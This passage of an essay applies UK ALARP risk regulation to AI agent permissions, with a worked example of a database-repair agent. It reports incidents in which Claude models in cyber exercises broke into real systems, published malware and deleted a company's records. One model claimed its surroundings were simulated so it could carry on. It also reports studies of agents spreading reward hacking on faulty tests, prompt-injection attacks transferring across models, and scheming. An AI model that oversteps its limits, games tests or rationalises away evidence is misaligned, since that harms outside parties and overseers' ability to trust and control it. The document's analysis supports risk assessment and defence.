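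Four incidents at Anthropic in 2026 suggest that the error can also go the other way. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of them on 30 July, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added the fourth in September. In each, a Claude model was in a cybersecurity exercise against a fictional target. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected, and it broke into real systems. One model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Another confused a real company with its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. A third stopped once it recognised that its surroundings were real, and the fourth broke into outside systems after failing to abandon the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)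 mentions a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing, in which the model was deliberately given internet access.

The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and had been told to attack something, so these incidents weren't failures in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. But the incidents are unusually useful for measuring risk, because Anthropic published how many records it searched.

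Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, close to the rate assumed for the database agent. But when Anthropic rebuilt the situation behind the most serious incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The average across all runs was still low because most runs never put the model in that situation. The database agent could also have a low average failure rate but fail nearly every time it meets a particular case, such as a half-finished migration between two versions of a table. Trials that didn't include such a case would miss the problem.

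Four of the six runs also attacked the same target in the same exercise, so they were hardly independent. The scan missed the fourth incident, which came to light only when Anthropic was gathering transcripts for an outside investigator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, a scale few companies could match, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic had not anticipated any of this in its tests before release. None of the tests combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

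During its incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took such statements at face value, but later concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The newer models took harmful actions in the rebuilt scenario only after correctly stating that it was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the 30% applies to the real world. Trials on a copy of the customer database have the same problem. The agent might be careless because the records are only a copy, or careful because somebody is probably watching, and the company can't easily tell which.

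### Copies and teams

Copies of one model share its flaws, and models from different developers share some flaws too. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in their competition, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to the next, which may have inflated these figures.

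Correlated failures matter when one model checks another. If 1% of attacks succeed against each model and the failures are independent, an attack gets past both once in 10,000 attempts. If half of the attacks that succeed against the first also succeed against the second, an attack gets past both once in 200 attempts. A company would have to test the two models together to measure the combined rate.

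Risk is harder to measure when agents work in groups, because their behaviour can change even when the model and its permissions stay the same. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, on the same software tasks. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep costs below a limit that made this impossible. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's safety score was only 3 points lower for the team.

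The teams tested the finished program less often, and were less likely to fix the harm when they found it. This accounted for most of the gap on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks designed to force a conflict, so the size of the gap may be different for database repairs. But the difference between 59 and 3 points suggests that the company can't test a single agent and then apply a standard correction for teams.

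Bad behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems that included a faulty test. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. The cheating rate was 7% among agents working alone and 94% among those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

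Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though by the rule of three its true rate of failing to report could still be as high as 3.6%. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

Suppose the company's agents share a log of past repairs. If one agent skips the check on the copy and the log marks its repair as successful, others may start skipping the check too. Their failures would then come in clusters, and 60,000 clean trials of agents working alone would be weak evidence of how safely the group works. The risk of granting the permission the engineers requested therefore depends on which other agents work with the one that receives it.

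### A published attempt to apply ALARP to a model

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether an engineering firm should rely on a complex model. Three of its five authors list HSE among their affiliations. The paper defines a model's risk as the expected cost of acting on the model's outputs. For each true state of the world, this is the probability of each possible output multiplied by the cost of the decision it would lead to, summed over all outputs.

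Their example is a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. They compared three options: an inspector examines every image, the model decides alone, or the model decides but passes suspected serious defects to an inspector. An inspection costs £350. Missing a defect can cost far more, because the weld may later leak or rupture. On 246 test images, the model was right 231 times.

For sound welds, the mixed option was cheapest at about £44 an image, compared with £350 for the inspector, but the inspector was cheapest for every kind of defect. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the mixed option is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

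The method gives a sensible probability to failures that did not occur in testing. The test included 60 welds with one particular defect, a lack of penetration, and the model identified all of them. Di Francesco and colleagues still put the chance of the model declaring such a weld sound at 1 in 64, rather than the zero that the raw counts would give, because they start from a neutral assumption equivalent to having already seen one case of each possible output. A failure costs nearly £100,000 on average, so this adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each image with that defect. A company whose database agent has completed 60 trials without a failure should likewise be reluctant to put the chance of failure at zero.

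They also put a value on further testing, which is worth something only if the result might change the decision. For 100 images showing a lack of penetration, removing all uncertainty about the model would be worth up to £5,107. If further testing would cost more than that, they consider the model's risk to be ALARP.

That last step is less strict than British law as HSE interprets it, because it stops when cost exceeds benefit, which is a disproportion factor of 1. The factor can greatly change what a test is worth. Suppose the company thinks there is an 80% chance that its agent destroys data once in 200,000 sessions, and a 20% chance that it does so once in 2,000. With approval in place, the expected harm is £4,000 a year in the first case and £400,000 in the second, or £83,200 on average. Withholding access costs £220,000 a year, so at a factor of 1 the company would grant it. A perfect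 test would let the company withhold access in the bad case, which is worth £36,000 a year on average. At a factor of 3, the average harm counts as £249,600, so the company would withhold access. A perfect test would then let it grant access in the good case, which is worth £166,400 a year on average. In this example, a company that applies a gross disproportion factor of 3 should pay more than four times as much for testing as one that applies a factor of 1.

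The example also assumes that the inspector never makes a mistake and that most costs are fixed and known. Di Francesco and colleagues call the perfect inspector unrealistic but chose it as the hardest standard for the model to meet. Their method can allow for an inspector who makes errors. They recommend monitoring because conditions change over time.

The method would be harder to adapt to agents. The weld model has four possible outputs, so 246 images are enough for a rough estimate of how often it confuses one with another. A database agent can write any command, nobody can list all the situations it will meet, and, unlike the weld model, it may read data in which someone has hidden instructions. The calculation would still be useful for comparing options, but its inputs would be much less reliable.

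### Whether cautious assumptions are enough

A safety engineer might reply that ALARP never needed precise numbers. HSE accepts calculations with uncertain inputs, provided the duty-holder uses pessimistic values and tests whether changing the inputs changes the answer. On this view, the company needs only a failure rate it can be confident the agent won't exceed.

For many controls, a company can decide without running trials to measure the agent's failure rate. In the worked example, having an engineer approve each write never cost more than 1.9 times its benefit, even for the safest agent. At a disproportion factor of 3, the company has to adopt a control unless it costs more than 3 times its benefit, so it has to adopt approval whichever failure rate is right.

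The reply works less well for deciding whether to grant access at all. Over the same failure rates, the ratio for withholding access ran from 55 down to 0.55, so whoever picks the pessimistic failure rate decides the outcome. If the company runs 3,000 trials without a failure and uses the upper limit from the rule of three, it has to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and refuse access. That may be right, but the company would refuse an excellent agent and a mediocre one alike, because 3,000 trials are too few to tell them apart.

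It is also unclear which estimate counts as pessimistic when attackers are involved. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in either 0 or 34 of 100 scenarios, depending on the attacker and the number of tries. Using the worst published figure would rule out nearly every agent that reads text from strangers, and using a lower one would need to be justified. A sensitivity test also can't cover a situation that nobody thought to include. Anthropic could have varied every number in its earlier tests without discovering what a model does when an exercise is accidentally connected to the internet.

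Caution is easier to apply to severity. Suppose the company keeps its snapshots for longer, so that it can restore nearly everything and a destructive write does £4,000 of harm instead of £400,000. If nothing else changes, the failure rate it can tolerate at a factor of 3 rises from 1 in 10,900 to 1 in 109. Demonstrating that rate takes only about 330 clean trials, which the company could run in the week after every new version of the model. It can't reduce severity this way for harms that nobody can reverse, such as a leak, or for those too large to price. Where it can, the main thing left to measure is whether the snapshots restore the data, which the company can test by restoring one.

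## Good practice as the starting point for permissions

Most ALARP decisions rely on good practice rather than a failure rate. HSE thinks its inspectors probably make most of their judgements by comparing what a duty-holder does with relevant good practice. The nuclear industry mostly works the same way, according to *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, which the UK's energy department (DESNZ) drew up with regulators and operators. If there were good practice of this kind for agents, the company with the coding agent could skip many of the trials it would otherwise need before deciding on write access.

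### How a practice earns the status

HSE decides by consensus which controls count as good practice, after discussion with employers, unions, trade associations and suppliers.

In ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an October 2025 guide for nuclear inspectors, "good" means good enough to meet the duty. Best practice goes beyond what the law requires. "Relevant" means the practice fits the circumstances, including any constraints from other laws.

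An Approved Code of Practice carries the most weight. An employer that follows the code on a particular point has done enough to comply with the law on that point. If an employer ignores the relevant part of the code, a court will find it at fault unless it can show it complied with the law in some other way. Regulators' published guidance ranks next, followed by standards from bodies such as ISO or a trade association, and then by an industry's settled but unwritten practices.

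HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) sets conditions for recognising something as good practice. The practice has to take account of the sacrifice, the benefits and what is technically feasible. It should eliminate hazards or control them at source where possible, rely as little as it can on procedures and protective equipment, and define when it applies.

HSE warns that even a universal practice may not be good practice or reduce risks ALARP. An industry can settle on a weak control because it is cheap, because a supplier made it the default, or because nobody has had an accident yet. For example, if every company let its agents use an engineer's own account, that would show only that the arrangement is convenient.

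A high standard also does not become compulsory just because a few companies have adopted it. They may want to be the best in their field, or may have promised their staff extra protection, and HSE lets them drop to the ordinary standard later. But HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* allows inspectors to ask whether one company's best practice has become good practice for everyone.

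### Why a calculation can't displace it

HSE's rule against using cost-benefit analysis to argue against relevant good practice makes sense, because whoever established the practice has already weighed the costs and benefits. A duty-holder allowed to redo the analysis could pick the inputs that suited it. In the database example, whether to withhold access depended heavily on the assumed failure rate, so a company that disliked a control could easily choose a rate that justified removing it.

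This bar is a regulator's policy. ONR says that relevant good practice has no legal basis and that duty-holders may meet the duty another way, although the regulator's view is likely to persuade a court. Existing plant is an exception, where the cost of fitting a modern control to old equipment counts. A company that already runs an agent might use the same argument against rebuilding its permissions, but it would be weak for software, because changing an account's rights usually costs far less than altering physical equipment.

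Following good practice may also fall short of the duty. In high-hazard situations that the practice doesn't fully cover, HSE may require additional measures. Where the consequences could be severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that failure is improbable. That preference seems sensible for agents too, because their failure rates are hard to measure.

### When good practice hardens into a rule

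Fingleton accepts the concept of good practice but thinks the nuclear industry misuses it. Designers treat the regulator's guidance as a list of requirements because they expect compliance to be the easiest route to approval, and some lack the expertise to argue for anything else. Some people mistakenly call it "regulatory good practice". Each new plant then sets a higher standard for the next one, even though the risk hasn't grown.

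His main example is the dispute over how high the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor lifted its spent fuel. The design put the fuel pool on the operating deck, as boiling water reactors normally do. Some inspectors cited a 30 cm lifting limit from Sizewell B as good practice, and some of the alternatives they raised would have increased the risk. On Fingleton's account, the limit may have been good practice at Sizewell B, but the inspectors were wrong to think it relevant to a fundamentally different design.

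ONR first responded with *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026), which announced workshops for inspectors and industry to clear up misunderstandings of good practice. In September 2026 it published a policy on how inspectors should use good practice. According to ONR's summary, the policy allows inspectors to draw on sources from outside the nuclear industry and is meant to support a genuinely non-prescriptive system without lowering standards.

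The policy's wording addresses the criticism, but so did the October 2025 guide for inspectors, which was published a month before Fingleton's final report and already stated that duty-holders could choose another approach. If designers copied the guidance anyway because arguing with an inspector is harder than complying, stating their freedom more clearly may not change much. Fingleton wanted the duty-holder to identify which practices apply and the regulator to challenge that choice in proportion to the risk. That would help only if duty-holders had the staff to identify them.

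The same problem could arise with agents. A rule that a person must approve every command might suit a coding agent that issues ten commands an hour. If an auditor applied it to an agent that issues ten thousand an hour, the company would comply by hiring people to approve commands without checking them.

### Whether agents have any good practice yet

Official work on agent security was still at an early stage in 2026. In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked how to measure and improve the security of agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The following month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to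 agents. The law firm Pillsbury reported that NIST was also arranging sessions with banks, hospitals and schools to inform future standards.

The closest thing to a detailed standard is NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts it to a particular use. NIST has proposed one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems.

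The replies to NIST's request show a good deal of agreement. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the requests that came up most often:

- a version of NIST's guidance written specifically for agents
- a layer of fixed rules that enforces policy
- a separate identity for each agent, with credentials that cover only certain actions
- least privilege for tools, interfaces and code execution
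- monitoring while the agent runs, with a way to roll back what it did
- human oversight that increases with the risk
- standard methods of evaluation

Other bodies have reached similar conclusions. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published a top ten of risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The list includes tool misuse and privilege abuse, and the document recommends "least agency", meaning that developers shouldn't give a system autonomy it doesn't need. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It tells organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before deployment, and to decide when a person must approve an action. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to limit the damage with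 safeguards that don't depend on the model.

By HSE's tests, this agreement doesn't yet amount to good practice for agents. Most of it consists of principles, and a company can't work out from "human oversight that increases with the risk" which database writes need approval. Many of the replies to NIST came from companies with products to sell, and a request for guidance doesn't count as guidance. No regulator appears to have recognised a set of agent permissions as satisfying a duty like the one in the 1974 Act.

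The filings also show a large gap between the reliability agents achieve and what some users need. The Princeton filing argued that critical infrastructure requires reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that runs 10,000 sessions a year would fail ten times a year at the low end of that range and once in ten years at the high end. A practice that is good enough for the low end may fall far short of what the high end requires.

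Good practice exists for many of the systems an agent uses, though. Database administrators knew long before agents existed that they should keep backups where a faulty program can't reach them, test changes on a copy, and give each program its own account. These controls still apply when the program is an agent. For new technology, HSE says to follow existing good practice where it applies and work from first principles for the rest. The company with the coding agent could therefore take the ordinary database controls as settled and do calculations only for the problems that agents create, such as obeying instructions hidden in a customer's note.

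### The safety engineer's order of controls

HSE and ONR both prefer duty-holders to eliminate a hazard rather than control it. ONR also prefers engineered protection to administrative controls, which are rules people have to follow. The table matches this order to the measures available for an agent. The first two plant examples are ONR's.

| Type of control | In a plant | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
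| Eliminate the hazard | Use a hydraulic fluid that doesn't burn | Do not grant the tool |
| Reduce it | Store less of a dangerous chemical | Grant a narrower tool |
| Contain it by engineering | Put a guard around the machine | Isolate the agent |
| Contain it by procedure | Require a supervisor's signature | Require approval |
| Limit the damage | Build a wall to catch spills | Make actions reversible |

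HSE recommends starting with the safest practicable option and moving to the next only after showing that the first is not reasonably practicable. The engineers' request starts with full write access, so the security team has to argue for each restriction. Starting from no access would require the people who want the permission to justify it, as ALARP does.

Withholding a tool removes a capability completely if no other tool provides it. An agent without an e-mail tool can still send e-mail if it has a shell and an internet connection. The company therefore needs to check what the agent can do with its remaining tools. A shell is so general that removing other tools but leaving the shell may achieve very little.

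The best direct evidence on withholding and narrowing tools comes from AgentDojo, a set of tests that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Agents handled e-mail, banking and travel bookings while attackers hid instructions in the data. One defence required the model to choose the tools it needed for the task before reading any of that data, then removed its access to the rest. With GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate from more than half to less than a tenth. Newer models resist attacks much better, so the benefit today would be smaller in absolute terms.

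The defence had two weaknesses that better models don't remove. It failed when the agent couldn't know in advance which tools it would need, and it couldn't help in the 17% of test cases where the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that pays invoices needs a payment tool, which is all an attacker needs to steal money. Limiting that tool to known suppliers would stop more of these attacks than removing unrelated tools.

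Written limits are worth having, as the tests by Qu and colleagues showed, but they work only while the model follows them. If the database itself rejects the command, the limit holds even when the model ignores its instructions, so this comes closer to what HSE means by control at source.

Isolation means running the agent where its mistakes can't affect other systems, such as on a machine with no internet connection. It only works if somebody sets it up correctly, which did not happen in the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. A factory would test a machine's guard before relying on it, and a company can test isolation by trying to reach the internet from inside the agent's environment before each run. Isolation also can't protect the live database from an agent whose job is to change it, so it only helps while the agent is trying its repair on the copy.

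### How often people really check

User approval is the most familiar control on agents, but it is one of the weakest in safety engineering's hierarchy of controls because it depends on a person's attention. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests.

That figure doesn't measure how often they approve without reading. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of requests. To measure inattention, someone would have to insert requests that a careful reader would refuse, and nobody appears to have published a large-scale test of this kind for coding agents.

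There is better evidence on how often people choose not to be asked for approval. A February 2026 Anthropic study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions, with nobody reviewing them first, in about 20% of sessions. Among experienced users, the share was more than 40%.

The experienced users were still paying attention, however, and interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. This is reasonable for source code, because an earlier version is always available, but a command can delete a customer table in under a second, before anyone can step in.

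Approval would probably work better if people saw fewer requests. The same study estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's API were irreversible. At that rate, a company that required approval only for irreversible actions would send its engineers about 8 requests per 1,000 actions. The difficulty is sorting the actions correctly, since an irreversible action mislabeled as reversible would get no check.

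Reversibility comes last in the table because it limits harm after the event, but it may deserve a higher place. A snapshot is an engineered control that works whether or not anyone is paying attention. A company that had to choose between snapshots and approvals for the database agent might well do better with snapshots. But the snapshot has to be out of the agent's reach, unlike the backup at PocketOS. Snapshots can't undo leaks, so for those the company has to rely on the measures higher in the table.

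### Where least privilege and ALARP disagree

Least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave its classic form in 1975, appears in almost all of this guidance. Under it, permissions depend only on what the task needs, whereas under ALARP they depend on how burdensome a further restriction would be and how much harm it would prevent. The two usually lead to the same decision, since removing a right that nobody uses is normally little burden.

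They conflict when a restriction is expensive and prevents almost no harm. Suppose the company has a second agent that answers customers' questions from a library of 3,000 product manuals. Each question needs only one manual, and nearly all of the manuals are already on the company's website. Giving the agent access to one manual at a time would cost £12,000 a year in engineers' time and prevent perhaps £60 of expected harm. Least privilege requires the restriction, but ALARP lets the company refuse it even at a disproportion factor of 10, because the cost is 200 times the benefit.

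ALARP can also be stricter than least privilege. Suppose the same agent closes accounts when customers ask. The task requires the right to delete an account, so least privilege allows it. If the agent deletes ten wrong accounts a year and each mistake costs the customer £300, the expected harm is £3,000 a year. For £600 a year, the company could keep every closed account for 30 days before erasing it, which would let it restore nine of the ten. ALARP requires this measure because it prevents £2,700 of harm a year and costs less than a quarter of that.

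A system could satisfy least privilege by giving the agent only the right to mark an account for closure and having another program erase it later. This is a good design, but it depends on describing the task as "mark the account for deletion" rather than "delete the account". Both are fair descriptions of what the customer wants, and least privilege offers no way to choose between them, so the choice has to be made by comparing costs and harms.

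Open-ended tasks make this harder. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the AI company Perplexity's reply to NIST, argues that many existing security mechanisms suit software with "tightly scoped and largely deterministic" behaviour, which agents don't have. An engineer who asks an agent to find a bug can't list the files it will need, because finding them is part of the task. The engineer's company can either grant too little access and interrupt the work or grant too much and violate least privilege. Perplexity describes security as balancing usability, functionality and risk, which is closer to ALARP than to least privilege, although ALARP gives more weight to safety.

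If a regulator recognised least privilege as good practice, the company could no longer use its calculation to refuse the restriction on manuals, and would have to spend £12,000 to prevent £60 of harm. This is the kind of result Fingleton complains about. Under HSE's own tests, however, a good practice should take account of the sacrifice and define its scope, and least privilege in its pure form does neither. A regulator could instead recognise a narrower rule that gives an agent no write access to tables its task doesn't change, no access to backups, and no access to personal details it doesn't need. That rule wouldn't cover the public manuals, so the company could decide whether to restrict them based on cost.

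## Deciding whether to grant a capability at all

ALARP mostly governs how people carry out an activity that somebody has already chosen. The mine in Edwards was going to produce coal, and the court only had to decide whether its owner should have propped the road. The engineers' request raises the earlier question of whether the agent should write to the live database at all. The worked example treated refusal as one more control, which would cost the company £220,000 a year and prevent £40,000 of harm. That keeps the arithmetic simple, but refusing an activity is a bigger step than putting a guard on it, and HSE limits its own power to refuse activities.

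HSE accepts that it could not reject a design, and so stop a business from going ahead, if "the very essence or ethos of the business" depends on that design. It would only ask how to reduce the design's risks. HSE expects such cases to be rare, because most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways.

A security firm that sells penetration tests could rely on this rule. Its agent needs attack tools to test clients' networks, and the firm would have nothing to sell without them, so an inspector would ask how the agent is isolated and supervised rather than whether it should have the tools. The company with the customer database has a much weaker claim. Its business is filling orders, and its engineers already repair faulty records by hand, so it could refuse the agent write access and carry on as before.

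A start-up might describe its business as "autonomous database repair" so that write access counts as part of the essence of the business. HSE partly addresses this by not accepting a project's financial viability as a reason to leave out a control. The essence rule protects a business that can't exist without a risky design, but not one that would be unprofitable after paying for safeguards. Presumably it doesn't protect a risk in the unacceptable band either, though HSE doesn't say so explicitly.

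### Justification in radiation protection

In radiation protection, whether to allow a practice at all is a separate question that must be answered first. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie British law on radiation, has three principles. A practice must do more good than harm (justification). Doses must then be as low as reasonably achievable, and no individual's dose may exceed a set limit. A practice that isn't justified can't go ahead, however small the dose.

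ALARP might permit a capability that should not be granted at all. Shoe shops once used X-ray machines to check the fit of children's shoes. A shop could have shielded its machine better and shortened each exposure, but the children gained almost nothing from the X-ray. Under ALARP, the shop might have kept the machine, because it attracted customers and the shop would have lost money by giving it up. Similarly, an agent that sends a million sales e-mails a week may be profitable and well controlled, yet do more harm than good once the recipients' time is counted.

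According to the UK government, the British test is whether the benefit to individuals or society outweighs the potential harm to health. The environment secretary makes the decision for nuclear power. In July 2024, the Nuclear Industry Association applied for a decision on Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor, and Emma Reynolds, the environment secretary, decided in its favour, according to govdiff (2026), a site that tracks changes to government web pages.

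Fingleton wants to remove most of this step for reactors. He found that it can add two years and that each application costs the environment department about £750,000 and the developer up to the same amount. Regulators then examine the same issues in more detail when they assess the design and license the site. The United States, Canada, France and Japan have no separate process. His Recommendation 35 would treat a reactor as justified once it had planning permission, a site licence or a pass at the second stage of the regulators' design assessment. The government plans to start with a single decision covering all light water reactors, the only type justified in Britain so far. *Nuclear specific DCO reforms*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, says the application should follow within six months.

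Fingleton objects mainly to answering the question again for every reactor. He points out that the maker of a new CT scanner has to meet technical standards but doesn't have to prove that medical imaging is worthwhile. His proposal has a drawback, though. Official guidance tells developers to apply before they spend much money, and a minister will find it harder to decide that a reactor isn't worthwhile once it has a licence.

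A company could apply the same idea to agents by deciding once whether they should write to selected live tables, and then considering only how they should do so for each later request. It would have to define the class of access narrowly. In 2009 the energy secretary thought four reactor designs were too different to share one decision, and "database access" covers a far wider range of risk, from reading a copy to erasing every table.

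### Benefits that fall to other people

Justification covers everyone's gains and losses, but HSE counts only the duty-holder's costs in the gross-disproportion test. For nuclear power, this leaves out large benefits to the public. One reactor at Hinkley Point C will produce about 12 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and Fingleton estimates that this could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon from burning gas. A regulator who delays the reactor for an extra safeguard can't take the lost carbon savings into account, although regulators have sometimes stretched the word "trouble" in Edwards to cover wider effects when judging whether a plant should keep running. The government now intends to legislate so that ONR can consider climate, national security and economic growth.

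*Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) describes a more general problem, which is that government is under constant pressure to regulate, while the costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services rather than on departments' budgets. A company's security team has similar incentives. It takes the blame if an agent deletes a table, but if it refuses the agent access, other people have to repair records by hand or wait for late orders. Fingleton says of nuclear regulation that "the system punishes failure but cannot reward success", and the same could be true of a team that approves permissions.

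The omission can change the decision on the engineers' request. Suppose a manual repair reaches the customer a day later than the agent's would, and the delay costs the customer £3 on average. At 10,000 repairs a year, withholding access costs customers £30,000 annually. If the company ignores this, the ratio of cost to benefit is 5.5, and at a disproportion factor of 10 it has to refuse access. If it subtracts the £30,000 from the £40,000 of harm that refusal prevents, the benefit falls to £10,000 and the ratio rises to 22, so the company may grant access.

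HSE's rules don't clearly settle which method is right. A measure's benefit is reduced by any harm it shifts onto the public, such as fumes from a fan, but the public's costs don't count. In a factory it is usually easy to tell an injury from an inconvenience. But in the database example, both the lost records and the late repairs harm customers through missed orders and wasted time, so a company that counts £20 for the lost records has no good reason to ignore £3 for the late repairs.

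On these figures, write access is easily justified in the sense used in radiation protection. The company gains £220,000 and customers gain £30,000, against £40,000 of expected harm. But customers as a group lose a net £10,000 a year, and those who lose their records may not be those who get quicker repairs, so the company would still need a limit on individual risk.

### Useful risks in the courts

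Under Fingleton's proposed definition, proportionality depends partly on whether a measure might prevent a "desirable activity". This consideration would be new to ALARP but not to English law. The wording closely follows section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, which lets a court hearing a claim for negligence or breach of statutory duty consider whether requiring a precaution might prevent a desirable activity. Judges had taken account of an activity's value long before the Act.

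In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), a woman was trapped under a lorry a few hundred yards from a fire station. The vehicle that normally carried the heavy jack was unavailable, so firemen held the jack by hand on an ordinary truck. The truck braked and the jack fell on a fireman's leg. The Court of Appeal found for the fire authority. Lord Justice Denning said that a court must balance the risk against the end to be achieved, and that saving life or limb justifies taking a considerable risk. In March 2026, the legal education site LawTeacher described the case as still good law.

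Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council (2003) concerned a young man who broke his neck diving into a shallow lake in a public park, where the council had banned swimming. The council had already planned to plant over the beaches, but the Court of Appeal held it liable for not doing more to keep people out of the water. The House of Lords reversed the decision. In a passage reproduced in *Extracts from the House of Lords Judgement*, Lord Hoffmann objected that the lower court had never mentioned the social value of the activities it would have stopped. Most visitors sunbathed, paddled and played with their children without putting anyone at risk. Estates Gazette's *Lords rule on duty owed to trespassers* also quotes the judgment's warning against "imposing a grey and dull safety regime on everyone".

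Both cases were claims for compensation, so they don't decide what the 1974 Act requires. They would also be of limited help to a company that deploys agents. Denning added that the fireman would have won if he had been working for a commercial enterprise with no emergency, because making a profit is a very different purpose from saving life. In Tomlinson the danger was obvious, as Building Law Monthly's *No duty of care owed to trespasser in relation to obvious danger* explains, and the injured man had chosen to dive. A customer whose record the agent deletes didn't choose to take that risk and may not know that the agent exists.

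The main objection to counting social value is that people who are enthusiastic about a product may excuse its risks. Those who estimate the benefits often sell the product, and outsiders can check the price of a snapshot far more easily than a forecast that agents will transform productivity. A company may also count the benefit twice. The benefit is already the reason for tolerating a risk in the middle band, so the company shouldn't also use it as a reason not to control that risk.

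Much of this objection disappears if the benefit counts only against measures that would destroy it. Taking a snapshot before each write is equally burdensome however useful the agent is, and customers get their repairs either way. The agent's usefulness is therefore a reason to grant access but not to skip the snapshot. Fingleton's wording is broader, because it also covers measures that might prevent an activity "to a particular extent, or in a particular way", which almost any safeguard does.

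### When the possible loss has no upper limit

Some AI researchers worry about losses that humanity could not recover from, such as extinction or permanently losing control to AI systems.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply ALARP to catastrophic losses. They mainly criticise AI researchers for borrowing the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, without the risk management that should support it. If deploying a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, they write, the severity would "appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases this problem, because the person responsible may deploy the system once the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

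The gross-disproportion test can't do this for an unlimited loss. Suppose a catastrophe would cost *L*, and a safeguard lowers its probability from *p₁* to *p₂*. The benefit of the safeguard is

*(p₁ − p₂) × L*

As *L* grows, the benefit eventually exceeds any finite cost, so a developer must adopt every safeguard that lowers the probability at all. Changing the disproportion factor from 10 to 1 makes no difference. Refusing to deploy the model also lowers the probability, so the test would always require refusal unless refusal created a comparable danger of its own.

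If *L* is infinite, the calculation breaks down. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. If scheming carried any chance of an infinite loss, the expected loss would be infinite before and after the reduction, so the improvement would appear to be worth nothing.

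On a more charitable reading, developers applying ALARP can stop adding safeguards once nobody can name another step that would make a noticeable difference. That is sensible advice about how to deploy a model, but it doesn't settle whether to deploy it, because developers can still decline to, which removes the deployment's own risk completely.

Treating human extinction as a finite loss doesn't give a usable spending limit, because the limit depends on probabilities that nobody can currently tell apart. At HSE's current value of £2,264,000 per death, the deaths of 8 billion people would come to about £18,000 trillion. A 1 in a billion annual chance of this is £18 million of expected harm a year, so with a disproportion factor of 10, a developer might have to spend up to £180 million a year to remove it. The limit would be £180 billion a year if the chance were 1 in a million, and £180,000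 if it were 1 in a trillion. HSE's value was also meant for small changes in individual risk, and the total leaves out everyone who would never be born.

A finite disproportion factor therefore can't decide such cases, which leaves the unacceptable band, where HSE doesn't allow a cost-benefit calculation to justify the risk. The band's numerical limits don't help much, because scaling up HSE's criterion for an accident that kills 50 people would make the death of 8 billion tolerable once in 800 billion years, and no test could demonstrate a rate that low. Anyone using the band for catastrophes has to judge them mainly by the hazard, or rely on precaution.

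### Precaution and what it costs

Precaution means acting against a serious danger before anyone has established how likely it is. HSE recognises that people dread long-term or irreversible effects, but it expects duty-holders to allow for such concerns only for accidents that kill many people at once, or where regulations or official guidance require it. A company that treats irreversible harm more strictly than other harm of the same value therefore goes beyond what HSE asks for.

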